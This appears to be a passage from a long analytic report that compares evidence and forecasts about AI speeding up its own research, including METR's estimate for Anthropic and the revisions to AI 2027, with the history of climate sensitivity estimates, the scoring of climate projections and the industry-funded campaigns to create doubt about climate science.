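AI companies can usually tell whether a program runs or whether a change makes training cheaper. Legal advice and business strategies are much harder to check, and good examples of them are scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate without faster progress in other work.

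Evidence on how much data limits progress is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering and more training tasks. They also cite earlier work by Ho and others, who argued that most new algorithms make better use of existing data. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires experts to build simulated workplaces for training AI. One might contain the documents and spreadsheets for a company takeover, with rules for scoring the result. AI can help build these workplaces, so data might grow with AI's abilities, but the scoring rules still have to capture what good work is.

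Forecasters often treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts in nearly every field as one more stage of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people with later forecasts usually dispute exactly this step. They may accept that AI will automate AI research but expect it to lack data or feedback in other fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter. The objection is strong because the AI Futures Project itself calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

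### The speedup at Anthropic

In November 2026, outsiders published the first detailed evidence gathered inside an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

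The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may have been lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tuned their models more closely to the tests.

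Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. But when unreleased internal models are included, the faster pace continues after that jump. The change was also larger than some informed people had predicted, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

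METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its analysis of several specific bottlenecks is redacted from the report, so readers cannot check the part that matters most to the compute objection.

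Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of the extra pace to AI. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in use. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

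### How much of the speedup came from AI

Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings at first but came to doubt that AI explained most of the speedup. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any additional help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. This inference is sensible, but Anthropic has not published the figures that would confirm it.

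Tadepalli also questions how much AI helps individual researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported speedups reached 12x in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier put a more cautious figure of 7x into Greenblatt's model, which gave an overall speedup of about 1.6x.

Greenblatt measures this help as serial labour acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as AI being as useful as having every employee work four times as fast without AI. Tadepalli calculates that, at a sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental compute than give up its best AI. Making everyone seven times faster is worth so many researchers because a larger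 staff has to coordinate and often duplicates work.

When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a labour acceleration of about 1.3 and an overall speedup of 1.10 to 1.12. This question is better than the emoji polls because it makes people consider what the help is worth. But it covers only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, and Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is probably higher.

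If experimental compute contributed a factor of 1.24 and AI labour 1.12, together they would make progress 1.39 times as fast. This is close to the 1.4 METR estimated when it included other companies' models, but well below its main estimate of 1.9. Tadepalli's explanation therefore works if the lower estimate is right, but if the higher one is right, AI labour must have contributed much more.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than expected. The findings are weaker evidence about the second step. They count against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power, but they don't rule out a limit on progress at several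 times today's pace. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but still far from certain.

A trend can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as others. The shift to reasoning models began before most of METR's baseline period, so it doesn't explain the speedup since October 2025. A similar change in training could.

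By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the loop ran without people. Both statements could be true if AI speeds up many tasks but others still limit the overall pace, or if the effect grew after October. Only the report's finding came from an attempt to measure the overall effect.

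A week before that interview, Tadepalli had cited Google's recent success as evidence against a strong feedback loop. If better internal AI determined who made progress, Anthropic and OpenAI should have pulled further ahead, but Google's public models had largely caught up. Kavukcuoglu's remarks weaken this argument because Google may have caught up partly by using AI in its own research.

### The climate feedback formula

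Climate scientists can write their own feedback loop in one line. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the surface by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed except the heat that a warmer Earth radiates to space. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and warming melts ice that would have reflected sunlight. If feedbacks add *f* degrees for every degree of warming, the total must satisfy Δ*T* = Δ*T*₀ + *f* × Δ*T*, which gives

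Δ*T* = Δ*T*₀ / (1 − *f*)

Here Δ*T*₀ is the initial 1.2 °C and Δ*T* is the climate sensitivity. A negative *f* means that the feedbacks reduce the warming.

| *f* | Multiplier | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 °C |
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 °C |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 °C |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 °C |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.0 °C |

Raising *f* from 0.4 to 0.6 adds one degree to climate sensitivity, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds three. Very high sensitivities are therefore hard to rule out, because a small error in *f* changes the estimate more as *f* gets closer to one.

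The same multiplier applies to AI research while its feedback loop is weak. If human labour and computing power keep growing at a steady rate and AI adds to the research, the steady-growth solution of the takeoff equation is the growth rate without AI's help divided by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the strength of the whole loop from better software to more research and back to better software. If *f* reaches one, steady growth is impossible and progress keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% per point, against a threshold of 15%, corresponds to an *f* of about 0.6. A loop of that strength would eventually make software progress about two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI's help, but would not cause runaway acceleration.

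METR's finding of doubled progress therefore doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. If software normally provides half of all progress and training compute the other half, software progress would have to triple to double the total. An *f* of two thirds would eventually triple it. A single large increase in research input could also triple it for a while, until new ideas became harder to find and progress slowed. But a weak loop of constant strength would probably need years to have its full effect, so a doubling within about a year suggests either a one-time increase in research input or a loop that is getting stronger.

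The Earth radiates more heat as its surface warms, a well-understood effect that strongly limits further warming. It has also warmed and cooled by several degrees many times without runaway change, so *f* is below one for climates like today's. In the equation for AI research, only β slows progress, and researchers have to estimate it from a few years of data.

### The iris hypothesis

In 2001 Richard Lindzen, an MIT atmospheric physicist and prominent climate contrarian, proposed with Ming-Dah Chou and Arthur Hou that climate models lacked a strong feedback that reduces warming. High, thin clouds spread out from tropical storms and trap heat. Using 20 months of satellite images of the western Pacific, Lindzen's team found that the area of these clouds, relative to the area of storm cloud, shrank by about 22% for each degree of warming at the sea surface. They compared the effect to the opening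 of an eye's iris, because the shrinking clouds let more heat escape.

They calculated that the effect could contribute about −1.1 to *f*. If other feedbacks contributed 0.5, the total would be −0.6, and doubling carbon dioxide would cause only 0.75 °C of warming. This was a serious scientific objection because they proposed a physical mechanism, estimated its size and offered a way to test it.

Other scientists tested Lindzen's hypothesis within a year. Dennis Hartmann and Marc Michelsen argued that the link between cloud cover and temperature came mostly from clouds in the subtropics, far from the storms that were supposed to produce them. When those clouds increased over cooler water, they lowered the average temperature beneath cloudy areas, even if the tropical storms didn't change. Bing Lin and colleagues used satellite measurements of radiation and found that the clouds reflected more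 sunlight than Lindzen's team had assumed, so losing them would let in more heat from the sun. With the measured values, the strong negative feedback became a weak positive one.

The idea of a small iris effect survived. In 2015 Thorsten Mauritsen and Bjorn Stevens added one to a climate model and found that the model's sensitivity fell but stayed above 2 °C. In their 2020 review, Steven Sherwood and colleagues estimated that changes in the area of these clouds offset 0.2 watts per square metre, give or take 0.2, for each degree of warming. Dividing this by the extra heat that Earth radiates per degree gives about −0.06 in *f*, roughly a twentieth of the original claim. Without this effect, their central estimate of sensitivity would rise from about 3.1 to 3.6 °C. Lindzen was probably right that models had missed something, but he overestimated its size by enough to reverse the conclusion.

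Limited compute for experiments plays a similar role in the AI dispute, as a constraint that slows research and that some models omitted. The critics have already won part of the argument, since the AI Futures Project added this constraint and moved its forecast later. But nobody has measured its effect well enough to say whether it can stop a takeoff or only delay one.

### Independent lines of evidence

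Sherwood and colleagues did not rely on climate models alone. They combined three kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses:

- Satellite observations, detailed cloud simulations and theory allowed them to estimate each feedback and add them up, which gave an *f* of about 0.6.
- The warming since the nineteenth century made very low sensitivities unlikely. It was less useful for ruling out high ones, because air pollution has hidden an uncertain amount of warming by reflecting sunlight.
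- Past climates made both extremes unlikely. The last ice age was about 5 °C colder than the period before industrialisation, and its cold would have been much more severe if sensitivity were very high.

Together these lines of evidence gave a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1 °C. That is half as wide as the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C that a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated in 1979 and the IPCC gave again in 2013. For sensitivity to be below 2 °C, several different kinds of evidence would have to be wrong in the same direction. The lines are not perfectly independent, and Sherwood and colleagues tested how much their result depended on each.

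Takeoff forecasters have the beginnings of a similar set of evidence. They can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past growth in software efficiency and research input. Surveys and experiments show how much AI helps researchers, and scores from inside companies show whether progress has sped up. Other industries are a distant equivalent of past climates. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on fields from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress took ever more research effort. None of those industries automated its own research, so they are better evidence about whether ideas get harder to find than about how a closed loop would behave.

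These lines of evidence are much less independent than the climate ones. Capability estimates often use the same index, and most of the recent evidence for a large speedup comes from one company. Several of the researchers work together, as the forecasters do, and all of Cunningham's co-authors belong to the same new institute. The lines of evidence also give different results. Emoji polls suggest a labour speedup of up to 12 times, while Tadepalli's reading of OpenAI's survey gives about 1.3.

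Companies could narrow the range considerably with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on experiments, researchers and running AI for research, and how each amount has changed. The most direct test of the compute bottleneck would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. A much cheaper first step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

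## How the forecasts and the critics fared afterwards

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, long enough for others to compare many of them with the warming that followed. The AI 2027 forecast is 20 months old, and the main events it describes have not happened yet. But its authors have graded its early predictions and moved their forecast dates several times, first later and then earlier.

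### Seventeen climate projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001 with observed temperatures up to 2017. It left a 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years was too short a test. A projection matched if the difference between its warming trend and the observed one was within the uncertainty. Ten of the 17 matched, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little.

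A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Some old models assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, as RealClimate (2019) points out, and would have predicted too much warming even with perfect physics. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's heat balance due to greenhouse gases and other human influences:

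implied response = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the warming, Δ*F* is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched.

After the adjustment, five projections that had missed matched observations, but one that had matched, by J. M. Mitchell in 1970, no longer did. Like several models of that decade, Mitchell's ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made it too sensitive, and left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors cancelled, so its projected temperatures were about right.

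James Hansen's 1988 projections attracted the most criticism. The middle one, Scenario B, which Hansen called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Forcing rose 27% faster in the scenario than in reality, so its warming per unit of forcing was roughly 20% too high (1.54/1.27), which is within the uncertainty.

The Center for Jobs reproduces part of a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* article in which Patrick Michaels and Ryan Maue declared Scenario C, the coolest of the three, the winner. Hausfather and colleagues' skill score allows a check. A perfect projection scores 1, and one no better than predicting no change scores 0. For a single trend it is approximately

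score = 1 − |predicted − observed| / |observed|

The 17 projections had an average score of about 0.7. On temperature alone, Scenario C scored higher than Scenario B, 0.66 to 0.48. But Hansen assumed in Scenario C that forcing would stop rising after 2000, and it kept rising. Per unit of forcing, B scores 0.79 and C scores 0.28, although this method works poorly for a scenario as unlike reality as C.

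Later data favour Scenario B over Scenario C even without the adjustment. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* gives an observed trend of 0.23 °C per decade since 1984, compared with 0.29 in Scenario B and 0.15 in Scenario C. Scenario B's trend scores 0.74 and Scenario C's scores 0.65.

Even after the adjustment, critics can fairly complain that most of the early projections overestimated future carbon dioxide, so people who used them to plan for actual temperatures got figures that were too high. Spencer, in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, makes a similar objection to the highest scenarios in use today. This is a reasonable criticism of the scenarios, but it doesn't show that the models respond too strongly to carbon dioxide.

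According to Skeptical Science, climate models from about 2004 match the warming since 1970 almost exactly but underestimate the warming since the early 2000s. The world has warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the past 15 years. The gap between observations and the models from about 2011 is now larger than it was during the slowdown after 1998, but this time the observed temperatures are higher than the models projected. Natural variability probably explains part of the gap, as it did then.

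### What the contrarians predicted

Johnson (2021), in *Climate contrarians predicted the world would cool—it didn't*, collected dated predictions by prominent contrarians. Skeptical Science, in *Comparing Global Temperature Predictions*, adds one by Syun-Ichi Akasofu, which it considers the closest by any sceptic. The table scores them with the same formula, using the warming rate of 0.23 °C per decade in NASA's record for 2001 to 2020.

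| Forecaster | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Syun-Ichi Akasofu | 0.5 °C of warming between 2000 and 2100 | 0.2 |
| Nicola Scafetta, 2011 | Steady temperatures until 2030 or 2040 | 0 |
| Judith Curry and Marcia Wyatt, 2013 | The pause in warming could last into the 2030s | 0 |
| Don Easterbrook, 2008 | Cooling for 25 to 30 years | below 0 |
| Henrik Svensmark, 2009 | Warming has stopped and cooling is beginning | below 0 |
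| Anastasios Tsonis, 2010 | 20 or 30 years of cooler temperatures | below 0 |
| Habibullo Abdussamatov, 2013 | Deep cooling from about 2014 | below 0 |

The best of these scores about the same as the worst of the 17 mainstream projections, which got 0.19.

Scoring both sides by the same rules also means not penalizing contrarians for wrong assumptions about outside influences. Svensmark and Abdussamatov expected the sun to weaken, and Johnson notes that no major solar lull has happened. But if the sun controls the climate and its output changed little, temperatures should have stayed roughly level. Instead, every year from 2015 to 2020 was hotter than any year before 2015.

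Johnson chose these predictions to make a point, and many contrarians never made a prediction that anyone could check. Gavin Schmidt (2021), in *Don’t climate bet against the house*, recalls that Richard Lindzen would bet on cooling only at long odds, which implied that he expected something close to the mainstream forecast. Two solar physicists who did bet $10,000 on cooling lost to the climate scientist James Annan and never paid.

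The results are more mixed over short periods, when a contrarian could win a bet and still be wrong about the trend. In 2008 Noel Keenlyside and other mainstream climate scientists forecast a temporary cooling, and RealClimate reported in 2015 that the forecast had failed. In a comment on Schmidt's article, a reader recalls that Annan lost a £100 bet that at least one year from 2008 to 2011 would be warmer than 1998 in one British temperature record.

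### Later dates and the newspapers

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model. With Lifland's median inputs and a superexponential curve, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About three of the five years came from the corrections for early AI help and for experiments. The project attributed the rest to slower expected growth in computing power and staff and to new estimates for other inputs. Only about seven months of the delay reflected AI progress itself, because the time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland expected.

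Newspapers reported that a leading expert had forecast a later date for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, the AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so comparing the two would show a delay even if the forecast had not changed. Several newspapers also presented results from Lifland's settings, the default on the project's website, as Kokotajlo's view.

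Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers were therefore right that the dates had slipped by years, although they measured the change badly. The forecasters admitted that they had not displayed the old medians or the new most likely year very prominently.

### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. In the scenario, the explosive phase begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication. At a pace of 0.65, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027.

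Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario had scores on a well-known coding test rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that matched the scenario. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the forecasters' incorrectly drawn graph, so anyone who relied on that graph would have thought progress was a third slower than predicted.

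The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, and they explained why they preferred the lower figures.

A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that AI's help with research, the quantity that drives the whole scenario, stood at only 17% of its predicted level. The critic argued that the 65% mostly reflected test scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up research. Lifland and Kokotajlo said the 17% figure was also low because they now thought AI had helped less in early 2025 than they had originally estimated.

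In July they raised the overall figure to about 75% because more data had come in, and in August they raised it to between 70% and 90%. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* discloses that they had by then dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the worst misses. Replacing old measurements with new ones is reasonable for judging how fast AI is progressing now, but it makes the August figure a poor measure of how much the forecast's score improved.

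### Earlier dates

The forecasts had already begun to move back towards earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected. They shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon currently takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the horizon required for full coding automation from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

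The table shows the forecasters' medians. The last row is for a harder milestone than the others, the superhuman AI researcher.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Full coding automation | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |
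| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found that the time horizon method and their two newer methods gave similar dates for the August forecast, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. They acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

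The largest change came less than three months later, after METR estimated the speedup at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speedup would put AI's help with research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, the scenario had done worst on this same measure. By mid-November, a defence magazine had run Croxton's (2026) article *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a headline about experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive the next year.

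Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive August settings had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. Events with a 4% chance should happen occasionally, but a rival model that had given this one 40% would now deserve ten times as much credit relative to theirs as it did before. They accepted that their model had been wrong and listed possible reasons without settling on one.

They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. That date depends on a small group of runs that were unlikely under the model, and on a measurement with a wide range. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. One of them continued the recent pace of progress without further acceleration and still reached the milestone by the end of 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the filtered model.

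### Benjamin Todd's scores

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared a wider group of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd.

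| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 | September 2026 |

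Todd thought the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. That is a generous reading, since 18 months is three times as long as they expected. AI 2027 was among the most accurate forecasts Todd examined. Forecasters also did well where they expected little change. They doubted that AI would have large effects on employment and economic output, and those effects have not appeared.

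These results are weaker evidence of a general bias than the number of misses suggests, because most of the questions depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, so when the faster progress continued, many forecasts failed together. Forecasters erred in the other direction on some questions about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses cases where they expected higher benchmark scores than AI achieved, and advises them not to change their views much as a result.

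Public critics had mixed results as well. Todd notes that Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, dismissed Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of the breakthroughs in mathematics as "pure fantasy". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was more careful. It predicted that events would clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027, and that by early 2027 AI would usually succeed at research engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. AI already seems to have passed that level, but the claim about Anthropic's prediction has yet to be settled.

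### Right dates from wrong models

If the November forecast is correct, AI 2027's dates were better than those of the model that replaced it. This would not make titotal's objections wrong, because titotal criticized the method without offering a rival date, and the forecasters confirmed several of the faults.

The bug in the original code shows that a forecast's accuracy can be misleading. When run from April 2025 with Lifland's approximate inputs, the published code makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast by November 2026, and the corrected code about 1.2 times. The estimate based on METR's report is 1.7. The mistaken formula came closer, but nobody had a reason to choose it, so its success is no reason to trust its next prediction. Mitchell's 1970 projection got the right temperatures in a similar way.

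Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's 2020 report with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive progress, and finds that most of its assumptions held up better than its challengers' did. But the report's headline date of around 2050 no longer looks plausible.

Judging the winner early is also risky. In December 2025 and again in August 2026, Lifland wrote that he was glad his personal median of 2030 had been later than the original model's, because 2030 now looked more accurate. Three months later he expected a harder milestone in 2027. None of these milestones has been reached, so only the agreement between forecasts has changed.

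AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued that modelling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The revisions give that claim only modest support. Outsiders could use the models to find specific mistakes and see why a date had changed, but the dates still shifted, and the largest recent change came from new measurements.

### Whether frequent revision is learning

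Forecasters who learn from evidence have to change their minds, and these forecasters said beforehand that their dates would move both earlier and later. They have also published their old dates, their reasons for each change and an unflattering first assessment of their accuracy, which people trying to escape a failed prediction rarely do.

If a forecaster makes full use of the evidence, past revisions should not predict the direction of the next one. Every recorded change to Kokotajlo's median between 2018 and 2022 moved it earlier, taking it from 2070 to 2027. It moved later throughout 2025 and has moved earlier throughout 2026. Lifland's median moved in similarly long runs. A median can drift later because time passes and nothing happens, but the long runs of revisions to earlier dates suggest that both forecasters reacted too little to each piece of news.

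A forecast should get credit for how much probability it gave, when it was made, to what later happened. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for full coding automation ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. If full coding automation arrives in 2028, both ranges will have contained the date, but Kokotajlo will deserve more credit because his was narrower. If it arrives in 2040, only Lifland's range will have contained the date.

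Some changes to the AI forecasts will make them harder to score. The headline milestone has changed from the superhuman coder to full coding automation and then to the superhuman AI researcher, and the dates now assume that nobody deliberately slows development. That assumption is as legitimate as an emissions scenario, but Hausfather and colleagues could adjust for emissions because scientists measure greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Forecasters would need a comparable measure of how much AI companies had deliberately slowed development, and would have to agree on it before they knew whether the forecast had failed.

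## How doubt about climate models was organised and used

Most of the contrarians' forecasts failed, but their doubts about climate models influenced American politics for decades. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway explain part of the reason in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a book about seven disputes in which a few scientists and think tanks attacked findings that most experts accepted. They connect the tobacco industry's defence of cigarettes to the later campaign against climate science through shared methods and people who took part in both.

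### The tobacco companies' plan

By 1953, the popular press was reporting studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. That December, the heads of leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to John Hill, who ran one of the country's largest public relations firms. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it. In January 1954, they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in more than 400 newspapers and promised to help pay for research on smoking and health.

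The committee funded real scientists, but much of their work dealt with other possible causes of disease, such as heredity and stress. The companies could mention these causes whenever someone asked about cigarettes. They could also say truthfully that scientists were still investigating, because the companies themselves were funding some of the research.

The demand for more research worked because scientists nearly always agree that more research would be useful. They still had plenty to learn about how smoke causes tumours long after they had strong evidence that it does. The tobacco companies treated these open questions as a reason to wait. They never said what result would satisfy them, so they could repeat the demand after every new study.

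David Michaels, an epidemiologist who once ran the US workplace safety agency, told Congress that fossil fuel companies had reused the tobacco industry's strategy of creating doubt. He quoted a 1969 tobacco company memo whose author wrote "Doubt is our product" and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and to establish a controversy.

### From cigarettes to climate

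The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, worked on both tobacco and climate. From 1979 he directed a $45 million programme of medical research for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In 1984 he founded the George C. Marshall Institute with two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, and they first used it to defend President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Conway said in KQED's *"Merchants of Doubt" Traces Roots of Denial* that casting doubt on global warming became the institute's main issue in the 1990s.

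Coal and oil companies paid for much of the wider campaign. In *Examining the Oil Industry's Efforts to Suppress the Truth about Climate Change*, Oreskes (2019) told Congress how the companies used newspaper advertisements, trade associations, think tanks and groups that looked like citizens' movements. The table gives some examples.

| Organisation | Who was behind it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
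| Informed Citizens for the Environment | The Western Fuels Association, a coal trade group | Promoted doubt about warming in the early 1990s |
| Greening Earth Society | The Western Fuels Association | Argued that extra carbon dioxide was good for plants |
| Global Climate Coalition | Oil, coal, car and other companies | Lobbied against limits on emissions |
| George C. Marshall Institute | Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg, with money from conservative foundations and later ExxonMobil | Published reports questioning climate science |
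| Cato Institute | A free-market think tank that received money from ExxonMobil | Copied the layout of the US government's climate assessment for a 2009 report that contradicted it |

In April 1998, people from Exxon, Chevron, the American Petroleum Institute, the Marshall Institute and other organisations drafted a plan to change public opinion. The plan is in the record of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Examining the Oil Industry's Efforts to Suppress the Truth about Climate Change* (2019). It defined victory partly as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science, and proposed recruiting and training five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate. The plan leaked that month, and it isn't clear how much of it the group carried out.

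Campaigners also attacked individual scientists. Benjamin Santer was the lead author of the 1995 IPCC chapter that found a discernible human influence on climate. The Global Climate Coalition and scientists from the Marshall Institute accused him of improperly changing the chapter after its review. He had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, as IPCC procedures allowed.

Historians have good records of these organisations and many of the payments, but the physicists' motives are harder to establish. Oreskes and Conway don't think money was their main motive. They argue that the Cold War had left the physicists deeply hostile to government control, and that the men saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. Even if the physicists were sincere, doubt they promoted to prevent regulation would still count as manufactured.

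Nierenberg's case shows how hard it can be to prove intent. In 1983 he chaired a National Academy panel on carbon dioxide whose summary played down the risk of warming. In *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (ed. Hamblin, 2011), the historian Spencer Weart called most of the book a convincing prosecutor's case, but noted that Oreskes and Conway could not prove that Nierenberg had deliberately distorted the panel's conclusions. Nierenberg's son and two co-authors had argued that Nierenberg's views were in line with those of the other scientists who wrote the report.

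### What Exxon's scientists projected

Researchers can use Exxon's documents to compare what its scientists told managers with what its executives told the public. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, found 16 temperature projections in 12 company documents and papers from 1977 to 2003. The projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 12 matched after an adjustment for differences in forcing. Their average skill score was about 0.7, the same as for independent projections from that period.

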